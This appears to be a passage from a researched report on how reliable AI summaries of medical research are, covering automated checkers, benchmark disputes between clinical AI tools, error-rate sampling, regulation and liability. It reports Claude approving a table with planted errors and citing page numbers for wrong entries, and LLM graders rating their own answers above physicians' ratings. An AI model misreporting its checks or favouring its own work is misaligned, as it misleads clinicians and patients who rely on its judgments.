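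Checking a summary one fact at a time can miss a false link between facts. "She should take half the dose because her kidneys are weak" contains two facts that may both be true even though one isn't the reason for the other. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped such linked facts and checked them together. GPT-5.4's score for finding false statements (F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.32 with single facts and 0.43 with groups that people had assembled. Both scores are low, partly because the model had to judge from memory. Letting it search the web and PubMed barely helped unless it could also decline to answer. When it skipped the 39% of cases in which it was least sure, its score on the held-out test answers rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

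An LLM used to check a summary needs to be given the source text. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three LLMs rated how verifiable three systems' answers were, without seeing whether the citations were sound. They gave all three systems nearly the same score, although only one had citations that a reader could verify. Telling a chatbot to look up the references doesn't solve this. *CiteAudit* (2026) found that chatbots don't reliably search for them even when explicitly instructed to.

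Speed is the clearest advantage of automated checking. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks the cited claims in scientific manuscripts. The tool took a median of 11 minutes per paper, or around ten seconds for each of the roughly 60 cited claims in a typical paper, and most of that time went to downloading the references. Its verdict matched the human annotator's 71% of the time. Most of the mismatches were cautious ones, in which the tool rated a claim partially supported and the annotator rated it supported.

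### When an LLM missed nearly every planted error

A language model can miss most of the errors in a table it is asked to check. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) copied information from documents into a table, as reviewers do before they combine studies. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the table against ten of the documents, and it rated the entries accurate. When they planted 39 errors and asked again, it found two of them.

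Claude confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct. It missed the swapped columns and rows, and it accepted three of four random sentences unrelated to the entries around them. For many of the wrong entries, it cited page numbers where the information supposedly appeared. Because Claude called the table accurate both before and after it was scrambled, its approval is almost no evidence that a table is correct.

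The test was small and deliberately simple. The documents were about health goals in town planning, not treatments, and much of the information was open-ended text. Claude received up to five documents at once, plus the instructions for the review, whereas a purpose-built checker compares one fact with one passage. The version of Claude tested also dates from 2024.

Newer models do much better at a related task. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract data from orthopedic studies. At least one model was fully correct in over 95% of the fields, and most errors were omissions of minor details. But a person still has to work out which model is right when they disagree, and extracting a correct value is a different task from noticing a wrong one someone else entered.

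The safest way for a clinician to check a summary with an ordinary chatbot is to give it the paper and one claim from the summary, ask for the exact passage that supports or contradicts the claim, and read that passage in the paper herself. She should avoid asking the chatbot, "Is this summary accurate?"

### Whether clinicians use the flags

A flag prevents harm only if the reader acts on it. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, do 75 reviews of AI summaries of patient records, about half of them with the program's flags. With flags, the share of important omissions that either the clinician or the program pointed out rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the flags.

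That gain counts every omission the program displayed, even those the clinician ignored. The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians corrected 56% of unsupported sentences with the program's help and 47% without it. But they corrected flagged errors no more often than unflagged ones, so the flags can't explain the difference.

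If readers correct only about half of the errors whether or not a program has flagged them, five of the ten bad summaries in the earlier example would still go uncorrected. The study is too small for that figure to be very reliable, but it suggests that designers should measure how many errors remain after the reader has finished, as well as how many the program finds.

### Why a check still needs an expert

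Automated checkers mostly test whether a source supports a statement, and they usually don't rank the failures by how much they matter to a patient. A wrong number of participants and a wrong comparator each count as one error, but only the wrong comparator would lead the doctor to switch the 84-year-old's drug. Jin and colleagues note that their model doesn't assess the quality of the evidence, the study's design, its risk of bias or whether its results apply more widely, so a statement that accurately reports a very poor study will pass.

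A checker that receives only the cited papers also can't find a trial the summary left out. In the osteoporosis example, it could have caught the problem with the comparator but not the omission of the newer trial in women over 80.

Checking a statement against its source also doesn't show whether it applies to the patient. Iqbal and colleagues had annotators label 2,524 statements from AI answers twice, once as general medical claims and once for the particular patient or question. The two labels differed for 124 statements (4.9%). Judging from the overall error rates, only about 23 of these were right in general but wrong for the particular case, and the rest were wrong in general but right for the case. That 23 is fewer than the argument for expert checking might suggest, but the models had the patient's details or the user's question when they answered. A summary of a trial is about the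 people in the trial, so mismatches with a given patient are probably much more common.

These reasons apply to today's checkers. Someone could build one that searches for newer trials and reads the patient's record, but it would need to weigh conflicting evidence and judge its certainty. AI tools did poorly at this in SciConBench, so the new checker could repeat the mistake it was supposed to catch.

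But human checkers make mistakes too. According to *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, when one person extracts data for a systematic review, error rates typically range from 15% to over 40%, and adding a second person reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. *EviSearch* (2026) cites an audit of meta-analyses that couldn't reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials. Expert authors had also missed the misattributed guideline statements.

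Jin and colleagues also compared people with a panel of LLMs on 100 pairs of claims and abstracts. Three annotators with biomedical training labeled the pairs separately, then agreed on a final label for each. Each annotator's own labels matched the final ones in 73 to 78 cases, and the panel's matched in 87. The comparison favored the panel somewhat, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which the LLMs had reached a consensus. Still, a doctor at the end of a long shift lacks the time and clear instructions these annotators had.

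A good automated checker is probably already more dependable than a tired reader at the narrow task of comparing a sentence with a passage. Catching 86% of unsupported sentences is much better than catching 15.8%, though the two figures come from different tests. It would be sensible for the program to check every statement and for the clinician to choose the decisive claims, consider what is missing and think about the patient.

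A randomized trial could show whether that division is right. Practicing clinicians would answer treatment questions using summaries of published research in which the researchers had planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers suitable examples, including altered numbers, reversed trends and claims stronger than the results allow. A trial for medicine should also include summaries that leave out harms or relevant studies. One group would have only the sources, another would also have links to exact passages, and a third would have automated flags. The program that produces the flags would also check the same summaries on its own. The researchers would count the dangerous errors that ended up in a decision, the correct claims that readers rejected, and the minutes spent.

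If, in a test with planted errors, the program alone caught at least as many dangerous errors as the program and a clinician together, the case for routine expert checking would be much weaker. The planted errors would have to be about as rare as errors are in practice, because people who expect a mistake in every summary check more carefully than usual.

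## How tools are tested and regulated before clinical use

A hospital that plans to give an AI summary tool to thousands of clinicians has to know how often the tool's answers are wrong, preferably before anyone relies on them. A doctor's check of one summary doesn't measure that. In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared leading tools and came to opposite conclusions.

### Two comparisons, two winners

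On June 12, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York. They compared three general-purpose LLMs with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which belongs to a widely used online reference work. The questions came from three places:

- 500 from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam
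- 500 from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' scoring criteria
- 100 that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT while caring for patients

Three LLMs graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote. Twelve physicians scored the answers to the NYU queries on a scale of 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* and from the *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the replies to them.

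| System | HealthBench | NYU queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, although they often disagreed about individual answers. The systems didn't differ significantly in harmful content, but with 100 queries only a large difference would have shown up.

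Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that three days later OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers whether they would run a new comparison. Their preprint appeared less than two weeks after that. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June, a collection they call Real-POCQi. They recruited 149 practicing physicians, who saw two unlabeled answers to a question in their own specialty and chose the better one on each of five criteria. The main measure was

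win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that physicians always preferred would score 100%, and one that won as often as it lost would score 0.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% | +38.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% | −2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% | −14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% | −22.1% |

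OpenEvidence also came first on completeness and ease of verification. Its lead in accuracy was larger among physicians with an OpenEvidence account (33.8%) than among those without one (22.6%), so familiarity may have helped but can't explain the whole result. Many of the wins were narrow, and counting only answers that a physician called "much better" reduced the lead in accuracy to 9.6%.

### Why the results differ

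Each side won on questions from its own users. NYU's queries came from people who had chosen to ask GPT, and the Real-POCQi questions from people who had chosen OpenEvidence. Clinicians probably learn which questions a tool answers well and ask it those. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer, but that is hard to reconcile with the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print, which are each a single sentence or less, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

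The choice of questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both groups also used HealthBench. In the NYU evaluation, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model on it. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence again came first, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy.

The change of graders probably explains a large part of that reversal. The 2025 preprint of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues) used a single LLM, GPT-4.1, to grade HealthBench, and OpenEvidence scored 74.3%. In the published version, which used three LLMs as graders, OpenEvidence scored 62.6%, even though the researchers don't seem to have collected new answers from it. UpToDate's score fell by 14 points after the same change.

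LLM graders may also favor their own work. Feng and colleagues had three LLMs repeat the physicians' comparisons. The LLMs mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much higher than the physicians did, and its ranking of the four systems had a slightly negative correlation with theirs. Combining the three LLMs' judgments didn't fix this. At NYU, GPT-5.2 was one of the graders on the panel and also got the top HealthBench score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines this bias using the same 620 questions and eight models. Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to a journal reviewer's request to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence.

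The NYU researchers also compared older versions of some tools with newer versions of others. They collected OpenEvidence's exam and HealthBench answers in September 2025 and UpToDate's in November, but replaced the general models with newer ones in February 2026. The newer models widened the gap, but it already existed in the preprint, where GPT-5 scored 96.2% on the exam questions. They tested every system on the 100 real queries in February. Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence in June, and it may have improved by then.

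Presentation could account for some of the difference too. The NYU researchers had no API, a connection that lets software send questions automatically, for either clinical tool, so they entered every query by hand in a browser. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three criteria, which is closer to the general models' totals but still below them. Feng and colleagues had API access and showed all answers in the same format, partly because copying text from a web page can garble or shorten it. Using the same format allows a fairer comparison of content, but it leaves out the effect of the web page on which clinicians see the answers.

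### Objections and interests

OpenEvidence's main complaint about the NYU study is that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so LLMs may have learned the answers in training. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company tried to show this by putting benchmark questions to other LLMs. The objection is reasonable, and the journal's reviewers also raised it, but it doesn't apply to the 100 private queries. The company has also been inconsistent about it. In July its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that OpenEvidence would not give researchers access for multiple-choice benchmarks. In September, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA.

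UpToDate objects to the sample of real queries, which it calls limited and impossible to reproduce because the researchers released only some of the questions. Feng and colleagues published all of their questions, answers and ratings.

Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence alleges that the NYU researchers had asked for its API to build a competing product, and that the paper came after it refused. The company asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that he and his colleagues stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests. The 2025 preprint lists his consulting for Google, which makes Gemini, and stakes in several companies.

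OpenEvidence was more directly involved in the other study. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, and emailed and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 it contacted, 1.2% completed the survey. None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, and Feng analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. These safeguards protect the analysis from bias, but not the choice of questions or of physicians to invite.

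Real-POCQi provides better evidence than the NYU study of which answers specialists prefer, because it had more physician raters, who judged questions in their own fields. The NYU study is more independent of the companies whose clinical tools it tested. Neither study provides enough evidence for a hospital to choose a product safely.

Preferences also don't show how many answers are dangerous, since a tool can win most comparisons because the other answers are worse. NOHARM, a benchmark from a research network called ARISE, comes closer to what a hospital needs. It uses questions from real consultations with specialists and rates the harm each possible recommendation could do. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, and in 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Most of these errors were omissions. The cases call for advice about a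 patient, not a summary of research, so the rates are only indirect evidence about summaries. Some of the companies joined after ARISE had published sample cases and its grading rules, which could have given them a small advantage.

Neither the NYU study nor Real-POCQi measured whether patients did better. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who works on NOHARM, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than randomized trials can finish. Oermann and Nadler disagree on most other points, but both suggest comparing patients whose clinicians or health systems use different tools.

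### How many summaries a hospital has to check

A hospital can run its own test on its own clinicians' questions. Suppose that reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no serious error, meaning one that could lead to harmful treatment. If the true rate of such errors is *p*, the chance of that clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is usually taken as the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

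(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table shows the rule applied to a hospital whose clinicians ask 1,000 questions a day. The last column is based on 18 minutes per summary, the earlier estimate for checking three decisive claims.

| Summaries checked without finding a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors a day at that rate | Reviewers' time |
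|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 | 30 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 90 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 900 hours |

The true error rate may be far lower than these upper limits, and clinicians will ignore some of the wrong answers. But finding no serious errors in 100 summaries is weak reassurance. A tool that makes serious errors in 1% of its answers, or ten a day if it gives 1,000, has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making none in 100 summaries. If reviewers find one serious error in 300 summaries, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

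The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error, but clinicians in simulations missed some. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of these errors, the limit becomes 3 / (*n* × *d*). If they catch half, finding no serious errors in 300 summaries rules out only rates above 2%. Having two reviewers work separately, with the sources open, would therefore help more than the extra hours suggest.

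The overall error rate can be low even when the rate on one subject is dangerously high. If 15 of the 300 summaries cover drugs in pregnancy and none of those 15 contains an error, the true error rate on that subject could still be as high as 18%. A hospital should therefore check extra summaries on the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm, and report those results separately.

### Why an update calls for a new test

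Three hundred error-free summaries from one version of a tool don't show that the next version will be as reliable. A new model may write better summaries on average but leave out information that the old one included. New search software can also change which trials the model receives, even if the model stays the same.

OpenEvidence introduced three new models in September 2026, according to Bruce, so the product has changed since both of the summer's comparisons. Clinicians may not notice such a change. The version Feng and colleagues tested had no version number, so they could identify it only by its date, June 15.

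After an update, a hospital can rerun its old questions and have reviewers look first at the answers whose advice has changed. This quickly finds new faults in the answers to those questions, but re-establishing the 1% limit requires another random sample. Checking 25 recent summaries a week would supply 300 in 12 weeks, but if the developer updates the tool every month, the hospital never gets 300 from the same version. In that case, it could use the full test for major updates and rely on the weekly sample to detect a sharp decline in quality.

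Testing these tools depends on the vendor's cooperation. Nadler says that OpenEvidence will give researchers API access case by case, and only if the company can comment freely on how they use it. A hospital has more leverage than a researcher because it is a customer. It could make its contract conditional on API access, advance notice of updates and the right to publish what it finds.

### The US exemption for software that clinicians can review

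US law doesn't require a hospital to run any of these tests, and a literature tool can reach clinicians without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
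2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

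Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that fails any one of these conditions counts as a device, which the FDA regulates. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) describes how the agency interprets the conditions. Because it is guidance, it doesn't bind companies as the statute does.

Tools that summarize research fit the exemption fairly easily. The FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that match a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers on related topics. The agency recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also identify missing patient information, according to the agency. It advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overload.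 Lotan and colleagues found an average of 33 references per answer, which fits this advice poorly.

The January guidance is looser than its predecessor in one respect. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The drawback is that a single recommendation doesn't remind the reader that there are alternatives, as a list does.

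The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. In its view, software for a critical, time-sensitive task can't meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't defined "time-critical". The exemption under the statute also depends on the software's intended use, so a company that sells a general reference tool could presumably keep its exemption even if emergency doctors consult it while a patient is deteriorating.

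The same emphasis on intention is the exemption's main weakness. A developer has to make review possible, but nobody has to show that clinicians do the review or that it catches mistakes. The FDA's guidance explains that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. In the studies of faulty AI output, many clinicians missed serious errors even without an emergency. A better test of the fourth condition would measure how many planted errors typical users find using the sources the tool provides. The FDA comes close to this when it says that some developers may need to do usability testing.

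Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is not exempt, because it meets the definition of a device. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk software, and whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Covington notes that the new guidance still addresses only tools for professionals.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

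The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Its Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 covers software that the manufacturer intends for purposes such as the diagnosis, prevention or treatment of disease. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually belongs in class IIa or higher, which means an outside body must assess it before it goes on sale. A program that only searches a library generally isn't a device, but it is much harder to claim that a program is only a search tool if it reads a description of a patient and writes a paragraph about treatment.

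The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. Its maker must then also meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) describes the provisional agreement to defer key obligations and clarify how the Act overlaps with laws on particular products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect that month and that the duties for AI in products such as medical devices now start on August 2, 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that manufacturers still have to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law.

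The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, which has its own device regulations from 2002. The British regulator, the MHRA, has generally not applied those rules to software that only gives professionals reference information, but software that interprets a patient's data may count as a device. According to Morgan Lewis, draft amendments published in 2026 would be the biggest overhaul of the pre-sale requirements for devices in years.

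OpenEvidence withdrew from the UK and EU in April 2026. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reproduces the notice to users, in which the company attributes the decision to "regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and invites users to make their voices heard. Telecare Aware considers the withdrawal a predictable result of the AI Act.

That can only be part of the explanation, because the Act doesn't apply in Britain, and even under the original timetable its duties for medical devices would not have begun until August 2027. Britain and the EU already had medical device laws, and a company that counts as exempt in the United States may have wanted to avoid having European regulators classify its product. British and European doctors can still ask a general chatbot the same questions after the withdrawal.

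### Who answers for an error

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians, published a policy on AI in April 2024. Ashoo quotes its central recommendation, which makes the doctor "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and answerable if a patient is harmed. The federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its output, but still expects them to interpret that output and justify their decisions.

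Holding doctors responsible for errors in AI output follows the ordinary rule for textbooks, laboratory tests and colleagues' advice. It also gives doctors a reason to check, and they know things about the patient that no developer can know. Ashoo objects that the rule depends on doctors being able to catch the errors, which the evidence has put in doubt. If trained physicians miss many of them, holding doctors responsible will compensate some patients but won't prevent many mistakes. Doctors also don't choose the model, see its error rate or decide when to update it.

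Jeff Tangney, the chief executive of Doximity, told Palmer that doctors care less about academic benchmarks than about whether a tool puts them and their licenses at risk, particularly when a health system has deployed it. He thinks health systems will eventually have to deal with the legal consequences.

Several measures would move some of the liability to developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Another 2025 Senate bill, the RISE Act, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI,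 provided the developers publish how it works and where it fails.

A wrong summary may be hard to classify even under the European directive, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the inaccuracy did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court would have to decide whether an AI summary with a tenfold overdose is defective software or bad information, like the column.

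A sensible rule would assign responsibility for an error to whoever could have prevented it. A developer can test for invented doses, retracted papers and claims that the cited trial contradicts, and can correct them for every user at once. The clinician is better placed to notice that a sound trial doesn't apply to a frail patient. The hospital that chose the tool could be held responsible for skipping a local test or ignoring an update. Courts would still face hard cases, such as a summary that left out the trial's age limit, which would have alerted the doctor.

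The guidance on using AI in systematic reviews, Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), resembles the medical boards' position. Four evidence organizations (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) backed it in a joint statement in 2025. Under RAISE, reviewers remain responsible for the finished review, including the decision to use AI. They should be able to justify that decision, show that it doesn't weaken the review's methods, and report any AI that made or suggested judgments, such as which studies to include. Developers should also disclose how they tested their tools and what the tools' limits are.

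Review teams are much better placed to meet this duty than a doctor between appointments. They work for months from a written protocol, and can have two people extract a sample of the data by hand and compare it with the AI's version before relying on the AI for the rest.

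## When a summary is acceptable as a reading aid

A doctor between appointments doesn't have time to check research as thoroughly as a review team does, and much of what she reads never affects a patient. She may only want to know which of this month's trials are worth an evening's reading. If she had to check every summary in full first, she might as well read the papers.

### More papers than anyone can read

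Zorcic and colleagues cite estimates that 75 randomized trials and 11 systematic reviews appeared every day in 2010, and about 140 trials and 80 reviews nearly ten years later. At ten minutes each, one day's trials and reviews at the later rate would take almost 37 hours to read. PubMed adds more than 1.5 million entries a year, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*.

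If 1% of the roughly 1,500 papers each week bear on a doctor's work, she has about 15 to read, which takes two and a half hours at ten minutes each. That is a lot on top of a clinical job, but some people manage it. Finding those 15 papers is harder, and a quick, rough summary helps most with that. Waiting for a systematic review to combine the trials is slow, since a review takes an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication.

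### Human summaries mislead too

Doctors who don't use AI rarely read whole papers either. They read abstracts, which often disagree with the papers. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017) reviewed 17 studies of this in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*. The share of inconsistent abstracts ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 39%. For major inconsistencies, such as a different main outcome, the median was 19%.

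Those figures make published abstracts look worse than they are. Eleven of the 17 studies compared conference abstracts with papers that came out later, by which time the researchers might have enrolled more patients or redone the analysis. The 19% figure comes entirely from such studies. A fairer comparison comes from a survey of eight psychology journals, in which an average of 13% of abstracts contained something that the article contradicted or didn't mention.

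Spin is more common. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* found it in 28 of 54 abstracts on arm and shoulder surgery, and *Three in every four systematic reviews and meta‐analyses* found it in 18 of 24 on a knee ligament operation. *Spin and reporting bias in the use of platelet-rich plasma* found at least one form of it in all 79 reviews of an injection for knee arthritis. But that last count included faults such as not reporting a wide confidence interval, and all three studies come from orthopedics, so spin may be less common in medicine as a whole.

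People also misreport the papers they cite. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations in medical texts. They estimate that 16.9% misrepresent the source and 8.0% do so seriously, usually because the source doesn't support the claim at all. The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s.

SourceCheckup found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the cited source. The 8% figure for human authors is probably the better comparison, because the 16.9% includes slips such as writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Human authors therefore did much better than GPT-4o, though the two studies used different methods and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Experts also make careless mistakes. One of the headache specialists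 in the study by Lozano and colleagues recommended "inhalation of 100%" and left out the word "oxygen".

The argument that abstracts mislead too has a weakness when the LLM has read only the abstract, because its summary can repeat the abstract's faults and add its own. If a share *a* of abstracts has a fault and the LLM independently adds one to a share *b* of its summaries, the share of summaries with at least one fault is

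1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If *a* is 13% and *b* is assumed to be 10%, the result is about 22%. The comparison favors AI only if the LLM is given the full paper and supplies what the abstract left out, as GPT-4o did with surgical trials under strict instructions.

### When a mistake costs little

The best argument for using unchecked summaries as reading aids is that a mistake may do little harm. If a summary makes a dull paper sound important, the doctor opens the paper, sees the problem and loses ten minutes.

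A reading aid should be compared with what the reader would otherwise have done, which is seldom to read everything. Suppose 60 papers in a doctor's field appear in a month, six of them matter to her patients, and she has time to read 12. If she picked at random, she would find one or two of the six. If she picked by title, she might find three. If she picked using AI summaries of all 60 and found five, she would be much better informed, even though she missed one that mattered and read seven she didn't need.

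There is some evidence that LLMs get the general picture right. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's answers to 216 questions from clinicians with summaries that medical librarians had written earlier. GPT-4 included all of the librarians' main conclusions for 83.3% of the questions and none of them for only one question. Its answers were already useful as an introduction to a topic, although nobody checked whatever else it had added. The references were nearly worthless as a reading list, because the librarians could confirm only 60 of 162 as real. However, GPT-4 had no search function in that test, in spring 2024, and current tools that search first rarely invent papers.

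### Digests written for clinicians

A research digest is purely a reading aid, because busy people read it to find out what has been published. *Trial Files*, the newsletter that Zorcic and colleagues run, is the best-studied digest written by an LLM. Software finds new trials in five leading journals, and the LLM summarizes them. An issue covering three trials comes out every two weeks, but every second issue covers older, influential trials instead of new ones. A subscriber therefore sees three new trials every four weeks, so most of the time saved comes from the selection rather than the summarizing.

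The newsletter had 648 subscribers by March 2025. In a survey, 42 of 43 respondents agreed that it made keeping up with trials easier, and the average rating was 4.7 out of 5. But only about 7% of subscribers answered, and the first 40 could get a coffee gift card, so the respondents were probably the keenest readers. The survey also had no question about whether they then opened the papers.

A clinician reviews each summary, but only against the abstract, because most of the full papers are behind a paywall. The clinician can catch a wrong comparison group, but not a side effect that the abstract omits or a result that it overstates. Thelwall found that abstracts overstate results in some fields.

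In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested four LLMs on a harder task: summarizing the history and evidence behind six drug regimens for multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) and a related disease. The summaries were meant as drafts for HemOnc.org, a free reference site that specialists edit. Two hematologists judged each draft. They thought Claude's needed only minimal editing in 66.7% of assessments, compared with 16.7% for Gemini and 8.3% for Llama.

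Neither hematologist found a hallucination in Claude's drafts, but the drafts often played down or omitted the drugs' toxicity. That is a serious flaw in a text about chemotherapy, and an editor who doesn't know the drugs would find it hard to notice. Each model received only 12 assessments, and all four models are now old. Rubinstein and colleagues didn't measure whether editing a draft took less time than writing from scratch.

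In a more recent comparison, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, people rated an LLM's summaries of an international consensus on rehabilitation after knee cartilage injuries about as highly as summaries by experts. The study didn't test whether clinicians who read the summaries worked faster or made better decisions.

### Do first impressions survive the source?

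One reason to check a summary is that it can sway readers before they open the paper. In an experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries shifted attitudes in the direction they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but position made no significant difference to what people intended to do.

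Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue. Doctors reading outside their own field might be similarly vulnerable, though the participants weren't doctors. The experiment also doesn't show whether the impression left by a summary lasts once somebody has read the evidence.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that, although with shopping. Its 278 participants rated four products after reading the description, again after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers wrote the negative summaries by altering real positive ones. Whichever source participants read first anchored their judgment, and negative summaries influenced them more than positive ones.

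But the reviews moved opinions about equally whether participants read them before or after the AI summary, while the summary had more influence when it came first. People who had read the summary could therefore still change their minds when they read the reviews, which is moderately good news for doctors who read a summary before the paper. However, participants often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. A trial report is also much longer and harder to read than a few customer reviews, so a reader may look for the result she already expects and stop there.

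A trial with doctors suggests that getting a first impression from an AI isn't always harmful. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group could see its opinion from the start, and the other had to answer first and consult it afterwards. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, which was not a significant difference. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

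The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the first impression it gave in that trial was usually right. In the Pakistan trial with planted errors, where it was often wrong, physicians did much worse. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but hardly helped those who had. Early advice has more influence, whether it is good or bad. A doctor who reads the paper before the summary protects herself from a bad summary but loses most of the benefit of a good one, including any help in choosing the paper.

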